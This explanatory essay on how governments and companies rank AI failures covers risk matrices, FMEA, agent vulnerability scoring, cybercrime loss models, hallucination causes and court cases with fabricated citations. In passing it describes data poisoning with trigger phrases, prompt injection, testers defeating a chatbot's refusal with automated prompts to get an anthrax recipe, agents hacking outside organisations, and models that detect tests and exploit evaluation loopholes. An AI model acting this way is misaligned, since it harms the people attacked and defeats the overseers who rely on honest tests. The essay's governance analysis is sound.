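# Which AI failures should governance tackle first? Fairness, reliability and the ranking of AI risks

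## What does it mean to rank AI failures, and who has to do it?

Ranking AI failures means deciding which ones should get money, staff and testing time first. An AI system may state falsehoods, make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, follow an attacker's instructions, or help somebody build a weapon. Researchers at MIT keep a database of more than 1,700 AI risks collected from 65 frameworks. Nobody can work on all of them at once, so companies and governments rank them, sometimes in a published policy and sometimes only through what they test, fund or leave out.

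### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". If a kettle full of boiling water is in a kitchen where a toddler plays, the boiling water is the hazard and a scald is the harm. Severity is how bad the scald would be, from a red patch to burns that need surgery. Likelihood depends on how often the child is in the kitchen, how easily the kettle tips, and whether an adult is close enough to catch it. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so the same hazard poses a much smaller risk in a house without children.

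A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. ISO/IEC puts controls in a fixed order. A safer design comes first (a kettle that does not spill when it falls), then a guard (a gate across the kitchen door), and finally information for the user (a warning label), because guards fail and people ignore labels. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these controls are in place, such as the risk that somebody will leave the gate open. Controls can also create new hazards, since an adult carrying a hot pan can trip over the gate.

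Most of this applies easily to AI, except the definition of "harm". ISO/IEC counts only injury to health and damage to property or the environment. A bank's model that wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant does no harm in that sense, unless the refusal damages the applicant's health. This definition therefore excludes most discrimination from the ranking before anyone estimates how likely it is. OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, uses a wider definition that includes mental, social and economic effects. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, also includes threats to civil liberties and rights. NIST is now revising the framework.

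### The failures that compete for attention

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place. NIST prefers the word "confabulation" in its guidance on generative AI. No combination of current methods removes these errors entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. They matter more in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and leave people less time to step in.

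Error rates are unequal when a system makes mistakes more often for some groups than for others. For example, a hiring tool might reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) identifies unrepresentative samples as a common source of statistical bias.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later. The attacker might publish web pages that pair a rare phrase with insecure code and wait for a developer to collect them for training. The trained model can then behave normally until the phrase appears in its input.

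An adversarial attack manipulates the input to a trained model, not its training data. One form is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and an AI assistant processing that text for a user carries out the instruction as though the user had typed it.

Misuse differs from both in that the system may do exactly what its user wants. The user intends harm, usually to somebody else. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, counts faked intimate images, extortion, fraud, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as misuse.

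Loss of control means that a system does something the people responsible for it did not intend and cannot reliably stop. Two disclosures in July 2026 showed on a small scale how it might start. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Experts described the break-in as an illustration of both lost control and AI-run cyberattack (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

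### Failures with an attacker and without one

Hallucination and unequal error rates can occur without an adversary, but data poisoning, adversarial attacks and misuse all involve one. This difference affects how well test results predict later failures. If nobody is trying to make a system fail, a tester can sample ordinary use, count the errors and expect roughly the same error rate next month. An attacker makes that estimate unreliable by searching for an input that causes a failure and then using it repeatedly.

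The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, they had a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. If they had stopped after the first few questions, they would have recorded a perfect score. The institute's testers also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The time, skill and access an attack requires are more informative than an average error rate. NIST (2026) takes this approach in a draft taxonomy from November, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

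The anthrax exercise also shows that the categories overlap. It was an adversarial attack on the chatbot's safeguards, and outside a laboratory it would have been misuse as well.

Loss of control fits this division badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to write, classes it as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and no outsider causes it. But the report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. When models do this, a clean test result deserves as much suspicion as it would if an attacker were involved.

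Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which are effects on society such as disruption of the labour market. EU law uses "systemic risks" differently, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other products run on them. The European Commission's list of systemic risks, which McNeil quotes, includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

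### Reliability, robustness, security and two kinds of fairness

"Reliable", "robust" and "secure" mean different things, though people often use them all to mean "works properly". Under the definitions that NIST adopts, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, such as for a year in the hospital where its makers tried it out. It is robust if it keeps up that performance when circumstances change, for instance during a flu epidemic or with patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. It is secure if its protections stop hostile outsiders from reading the records, altering the results or knocking the system offline.

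A system is fair if it has no unjustified differences in treatment or error between groups. The triage software would be unfair if it missed heart attacks more often in women than in men for no good reason. It could still score well on overall accuracy if most of the heart patients in the test were men. It could also be very hard to hack; NIST lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among its examples of an undesirable result. A system with equal error rates across groups can still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities cannot use it.

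Fairness in a second sense applies to policies rather than systems, and means a just division of the risk that remains. Suppose a government buys a fraud detector with identical error rates for every ethnic group, and runs it only on people who claim benefits. The detector treats the ethnic groups equally, but claimants bear every false accusation, while tax evaders and company directors bear none. British safety regulation partly allows for this concern. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* gives an offence to society's "collective sense of equity and fairness" as a possible reason for controlling a risk.

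### Who does the ranking, and what they are short of

Developers rank AI failures when they decide what to test before a release. They are short of time and expert testers, and their tests may be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

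Organisations that deploy a system, such as hospitals or banks, rank failures again for their own setting, but they tend to lack staff and knowledge of the model. They may also not recognise risks that their own use creates. The developer, as NIST points out, often does not know how customers will use its system. A hospital might well worry most about missed diagnoses, while the company behind the underlying model worries most about weapons.

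Lawmakers choose which systems and harms to cover at all, and they have limited political attention to give. Budgets and timetables are rough indications of where it goes. In October 2026 the British government announced £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same announcement included £10 million a year to study how AI will affect jobs. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but its lawmakers postponed the rules for standalone "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, as reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

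Regulators then choose what to inspect, and what they mostly lack is people. Britain's factory inspectorate had four inspectors for thousands of mills when it was created in 1833, as Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The EU's AI Office is better staffed, but still short of people. It alone enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities check most other systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In July 2026 it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission wants 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

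The staff's backgrounds matter as well as their number. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such a unit will presumably find a hacking risk easier to investigate than a subtle pattern of discrimination. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and could start with cyber risks. But Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

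The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory power, so it can use its ranking to choose what to study but not to require companies to fix anything. Staff below its senior leadership earn at most £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The Star. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year.

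### Largest, first, intolerable

People who argue about priorities often treat three questions as one: which risk is largest, which to work on first, and which is intolerable no matter what it takes to prevent.

The largest risk is the one with the worst combination of likelihood and severity, though combining the two into a score is harder than it sounds. NIST says the highest risks call for "the most urgent prioritization". That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it leaves out how much the work would reduce each risk. Suppose that hallucinations in a product cost its users £10 million a year, that prompt injection costs them £1 million, and that the developer has £500,000 to spend on one or the other. Spending it on hallucination would cut those losses by 2 percent, saving £200,000 a year, while spending it on prompt injection would cut those losses by 60 percent, saving £600,000. Prompt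 injection should then come first, even though hallucination is ten times the larger risk. Timing can also change the order, since a developer who wants to keep poisoned data out of a model has to check the data before training.

Deciding whether a risk is intolerable differs from ranking it, because the answer sets a limit. British industrial regulators have long kept the two questions separate. Risktec, a safety consultancy, describes their scheme as three bands. In the top band, nothing justifies the risk "save in extraordinary circumstances". In the middle band, a risk is tolerable only if reducing it further is impracticable or would cost far more than the improvement is worth. In the bottom band, it is enough to make sure that the risk stays low. The scheme goes back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* from HSE, Britain's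 workplace-safety regulator.

NIST has a version of the top band for AI. It says that development and deployment should stop safely when severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and stay stopped until the risks can be managed. NIST leaves it to organisations, industries and lawmakers to decide how much risk is too much. A small risk can also be intolerable. For example, a lender that learns its model is rejecting people because of their race should stop using it, even if the model has affected only forty applicants and replacing it would cost more than the total they asked to borrow.

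## How is an AI risk scored, and when do the scores mislead?

Most scoring methods combine estimates of a harm's likelihood and severity into a single number or colour. The simplest way is to multiply the two estimates. If a chatbot has a 2 percent chance of costing its owner £500,000 this year, the expected loss is £10,000. The owner will actually lose either £500,000 or nothing, but the expected loss lets them compare this risk with others.

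ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts its process to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, describes five stages in which an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies what could go wrong, estimates likelihood and consequences, compares the estimates with its criteria, and then reduces any risk it finds unacceptable. The estimates can be words, scores or probability distributions, and the standards do not require multiplying likelihood by consequences. Because the "objectives" in ISO 31000 are the organisation's own, a bank could record a discriminatory lending model as a threat to its licence and reputation without counting what the rejected applicants lose.

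### The coloured matrix

Few organisations have probabilities they trust, so many use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each band has a score, and each cell has a colour from green to red, often based on the product of its two scores. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, organisations use them to rank hazards, justify proposals and check whether controls have worked. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also accepts them. One of its examples, quoted by Ziosi and colleagues, consists only of "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

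A matrix can place a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers customers' emails and can look up their accounts. Risk A is a prompt injection that makes the agent leak account data. It has a 9 percent chance of happening this year and would cost £900,000. Risk B is a hallucinated refund policy that the company has to honour. It has an 11 percent chance of happening and would cost £110,000. On the company's matrix, a likelihood of 1–10 percent scores 2 and 10–50 percent scores 3. Any loss between £100,000 and £1 million scores 3 for severity.

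| | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A (leaked data) | 9% | £900,000 | £81,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Risk B (false refund policy) | 11% | £110,000 | £12,100 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

B ranks first, although A's expected loss is almost seven times as large. B's likelihood is only two percentage points higher, but that puts it in a higher band. A's loss is eight times B's, but both losses fall in the same band. Moving the likelihood boundary would remove this error but cause another pair to be misranked. A's cell covers expected losses from £1,000 to £100,000, and B's covers £10,000 to £500,000. If one risk from each cell has an expected loss between £10,000 and £100,000, where the ranges overlap, readers cannot tell from the scores which expected loss is larger.

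Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when common harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

A matrix with only two bands on each side, split at 50 percent likelihood and a £500,000 loss, can rank risks in the wrong order. A 40 percent chance of losing £350,000 is green because both the likelihood and the loss are low. A 10 percent chance of losing £650,000 is amber because the loss is high. But the green risk has an expected loss of £140,000, compared with £65,000 for the amber one. If every risk on the list follows the same trade-off, with £100,000 less at stake for each extra 10 percentage points of likelihood, then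 every green risk has a larger expected loss than every amber one, and tossing a coin would give a better ranking. AI failures may well follow a rough version of this pattern, since chatbots make small factual errors all the time, whereas an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties would be very rare.

Careful design prevents some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix ranking will agree with a quantitative one. At a minimum, every red risk should be larger than every green one. This means no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red, because that band includes events whose likelihood, and therefore expected loss, is close to zero, and some green risks are larger than that. This is a problem for ranking AI risks, because the release of an engineered virus would probably fall in the lowest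 band. The designer can either keep that risk out of the red cells or accept that some red risks are smaller than some green ones. I would prefer a separate rule for catastrophic harms, outside the matrix.

Defenders of matrices accept much of the mathematical criticism. The risk consultant Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for prompting discussion, keeping workshops on track and giving quick results. Talbot thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and objects that critics test poorly defined matrices without the information people would normally bring to them. That objection is fair when the people in a meeting know the system, because somebody can point out that the £900,000 leak belongs above the refunds. A board that sees only a 6 and a 9 on a slide can't make that correction. Cox also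 found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with value ranges and probability distributions.

### Adding detection to the score

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adds a third estimate. Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. They rate each failure from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and difficulty of detection. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team works on the failures with the highest numbers first and rates them again after fixing them.

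Rating how hard an AI failure is to detect makes sense. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that language models can fail in ways that mask their errors. A program crash is obvious, but a fluent summary of a patient's records that omits one allergy looks just like a correct one.

Suppose a hospital rates an AI tool's omission of allergies at 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection. The tool also often leaves out the referring doctor's name, which the hospital rates at 3, 9 and 8. Multiplying the ratings gives 216 for both failures, although the first could kill a patient and the second mostly wastes staff time. The ratings only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product has no clear meaning. In 2019 the American and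 German car industries replaced this score in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

### Scoring attacks on AI agents

Security teams use a standard 0-to-10 score for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted it to AI agents as AIVSS, now at version 0.8, because a flaw can do more damage in software that acts on its own. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is worse if an agent can read the data and email it to a competitor.

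The assessor rates the agent on ten factors, including its autonomy, its access to tools, its opacity, its memory between sessions and its ability to modify itself. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation then has two steps:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- Final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

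A flaw with a CVSS score of 5, a working demonstration and no safeguards would get a final score of 7.9, or "high", in an agent whose factors add up to 6, because the uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97, or 2.91. In a simpler tool whose factors add up to 1, the same flaw would get 5.5, or "medium". When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP recommends restricting what the agent can do, because patching the flaw alone will barely lower the risk.

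The mitigation factor can outweigh all ten factor ratings. An assessor's judgement that the safeguards are strong multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, a "medium". OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and that evidence from real deployments should eventually correct.

OWASP also advises users not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are "critical". This helps avoid false precision, but the bands have the same boundary problem as the matrix, since 7.0 counts as equivalent to 8.9 but not to 6.9. The calculation also requires a security flaw. A hiring model that rejects too many qualified women has no CVSS score, so a company that ranks AI failures only by security scores will leave discrimination off its list.

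### What NIST puts first, and what else counts

NIST covers a wider range of failures in its AI Risk Management Framework and prescribes no formula. It warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources. It suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on sensitive data, such as personal information, and to systems whose outputs affect people. Systems that interact only with other computers and use no sensitive data may start with a lower priority, but NIST still wants organisations to reassess them regularly in case they affect people indirectly.

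The framework's passage on safety gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. But NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that sets out practical tasks, bases priority on impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". A potentially fatal but very unlikely failure therefore does not automatically come first or take a hospital's whole budget.

Considering how much a control would help can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of hallucination and prompt injection, and that depends partly on which methods are available. Considering whether the harm can be undone can also reverse a ranking. A benefits office can at least repay the money to someone its software wrongly cut off, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again. If two failures have similar expected losses, there is a good case for working first on the one that cannot be undone.

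How quickly a failure causes harm affects which controls work. A lender that checks its decisions every month may catch a drift in error rates before it affects many applicants. A monthly check can't stop an agent from deleting a database in seconds, so the agent's permissions need to be limited beforehand.

A tiny error rate can become a large problem when many people are exposed. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a service with 1,000 conversations a day will cause serious harm about once every three years, while one with 100 million will cause it about 100 times a day. Assessors need to check whether their severity rating already includes the number of people exposed, so that they don't count it twice.

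Adding up the scores for these criteria would let a good score on one cancel a bad score on another, so easy detection might make up for permanent harm. Listing the criteria separately takes more space, but it lets someone make that trade-off openly.

### Modelling the path to a loss

Quantitative risk modelling replaces scores with estimates in real units. The modeller chooses a scenario, breaks it into the steps that lead from hazard to harm, and estimates a probability for each step and a range for the loss. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses. In 1975, an American study of reactor safety used probabilities for chains of failures on a large scale. For AI, the approach is "still in its infancy", according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

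Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and encrypt their systems. For the case without AI, the researchers assume 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack. Multiplying these gives $102 million in damage a year. The 6.4 percent is a product of several probabilities, because a gang has to succeed at every step, from breaking in to encrypting the files.

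The result looks more precise than its inputs are. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from the gang's available working time, 350 from records of past successes and 400 from the number of ransoms a gang would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200. They put the number of gangs anywhere from 1 to 40. But the model uses real units, so they could check it against real-world data, which is impossible with a matrix score of 9. Extended to everyone in the trade, its assumptions imply ransom income of about $600 million a year, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024.

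The next step was to estimate how AI changes each input. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware model, judging what criminals could achieve with an AI able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts produced the following estimates of annual damage:

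| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models as of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Models that solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one because the model multiplies uncertain inputs, which compounds their uncertainty. The number of gangs runs from about 4 to 58, and the chance of success from 0.4 to 15 percent. The most likely figure, $103 million, can't be compared directly with the $102 million estimate without AI. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second row is probably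 closer to the present.

The human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI lowered the risk, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for finding where experts disagree, since an expert who thinks 200 attempts is far too many can change that number and see how much the total changes.

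Even a range this wide can be too narrow, because most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack succeeds only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails 10 percent of the time. The attack succeeds 1 percent of the time if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other. Checking for such links gets harder as a model grows, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

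Scores can also mislead about rare, enormous losses. Cybersecurity models can understate these losses by assuming independence or excluding extreme values, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work. They asked experts about average damage, although a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the total. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of losses above a given amount.

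Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with a competing proposal designed to answer that kind of question. The competing method maps how attackers' abilities, defences and other variables depend on one another, and estimates the probability of crossing a fixed limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. It includes defenders' responses, which Murray and colleagues mostly left out. But it cannot easily represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after a new defence appears, and the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as the map gets more complex.

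### What nobody yet knows how to estimate

Even with better arithmetic, risk scores would still lack evidence on likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreed way to combine capability tests, usage data, incident reports and trials that measure how much AI helps people cause harm. A capability test shows that a model can do something dangerous, but not how often anyone will try it or succeed. Ziosi and colleagues also point to a lack of relevant historical data on loss of control. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 add a few cases, but still far too few to calculate a rate.

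The evidence on cybercrime may even get worse. To measure how much AI adds to the damage, researchers need to compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't. Jackson and colleagues expect that comparison to become harder as criminals use AI routinely, until controlled trials with recruited participants may be the only way to measure the difference.

Severity raises a different problem, because some harms are hard to measure even when they are common. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as examples, and say that even verbal ratings may capture them poorly. This could easily distort a ranking. If a company lists ransomware at $100 million and discrimination as "moderate", it has not compared the two, but ransomware will probably get priority in a budget meeting because it has a dollar figure. Inventing a dollar figure for discrimination would make the list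 look consistent, but the precision would be false.

There is also no settled way to add up unlike harms. One method is a weighted sum, which requires somebody to choose the weights. Another, from established risk management, allows an increase in one risk if reductions elsewhere are at least as large. In AI, this might let a developer offset worse error rates for a minority group with better protection against hackers, even though the benefits would go to other people. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

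## How often do the main failures occur, and what harm do they do?

Hallucination is the easiest of the main AI failures to measure, because a tester can ask a question with a known answer and check the reply. Unequal treatment is harder to measure because it appears only when someone compares many decisions. Data poisoning and adversarial attacks are harder still, because success in the laboratory doesn't show how many people are trying these attacks elsewhere.

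### Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles a large collection of documents. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If somebody's birthday appears only once in those documents, the model may learn how to write sentences about birthdays and still have too little evidence to pick the right date out of 365.

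The mathematical argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which a model has to say whether statements are valid, when half of them are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

- Error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

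The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays the term before it is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned nothing about a set of birthdays will get about half of the judging test wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100 percent when it generates those birthdays.

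A pretrained model's hallucination rate should therefore be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if all its training data was accurate. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text very poorly.

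In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and measure its progress with benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers this way.

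They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. With a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80 percent sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets this explanation beside two others. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that training on human ratings causes hallucination, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The proof matters least for setting priorities, because it holds whether a model errs on one question in a million or on every second question. If grading causes much of the problem, developers can do something about it fairly easily.

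### What the latest models get wrong

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and unanswered questions count as zero. Kalai and colleagues recommend the same scoring when the confidence threshold is 50 percent, except that they would also tell the model about the penalty.

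Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November 2025 that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out, because they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12 percent wrong and leaves the other 9 percent unanswered or only partly answered. The firm also made the test harder in between by removing questions that models no longer found difficult.

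The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 72.6 percent in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Since it got 67.2 percent of the questions right, it was wrong on about 24 percent of the whole test.

The same model is a good example of the problem that worries Kalai and colleagues. Its accuracy of 67.2 percent was the highest the firm had measured up to then, two points above the earlier Claude Fable 5. But it also attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer, and its hallucination rate was nine points higher. An ordinary leaderboard would have recorded an improvement, although the model's net score was no better than its predecessor's.

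A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that has very little knowledge can do well on this measure by declining to answer. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 percent, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8 percent.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 is well ahead if each wrong answer cancels one right answer. But when a nurse is looking up doses, a wrong answer might cancel nine right ones. Fable 5.2 would then lose 108 points for the 12 percent of questions it gets wrong and earn 79 for those it gets right, so a model that always declined would score higher. Fable 5.2 might well decline more often if its instructions mentioned that penalty. The questions are deliberately difficult, so 12 percent is not a good estimate of its error rate in everyday use.

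### Invented cases in court

Court decisions are the best public record of what hallucinations do outside a test, because a judge who finds an invented case usually writes about it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of these decisions. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A few days earlier, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reported that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

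The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two lawyers suing an airline over an injury filed a document citing at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court asked for copies, they supplied some that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge named on a fake opinion. Clients can lose more than their lawyers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists another 2023 case, in which a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man representing himself and made him pay legal costs.

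The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin told Robert that there were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributed the fall mostly to better models and tools. Part of the fall may come from delays in recording cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting all the 2026 cases from November's total leaves 944 for earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added more than 200 older cases after the year ended, and the figures for the latest quarters will grow too.

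Other researchers disagree about the trend. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, with the number rising each year. But Sobel, Liu and Park searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

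These findings conflict less than they seem to. A thousand bad filings among two million would be one in 2,000, and Sobel and colleagues point out that people make citation errors too, so ordinary typos could hide an increase of that size. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's count includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it misses every fake that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings were written with the help of AI, so an error rate can't be calculated. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

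Controls work very well on the crudest errors, such as citations to cases that don't exist. Anyone can look up a citation for free in a collection of more than 18 million, which would have been enough to catch the error by the self-represented litigant in Maine. In an experiment described in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an AI agent built on GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation, 84 percent of the passages that misrepresented what a real case said, and 82.8 percent of errors overall. Those figures don't include false alarms, which also take up a court's time.

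The remaining errors are harder to see. In tests Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client could have contested, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A database lookup doesn't catch these errors, because the cases exist. Search tools don't eliminate errors either. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. Today's products are probably better, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

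### Unequal treatment in hiring

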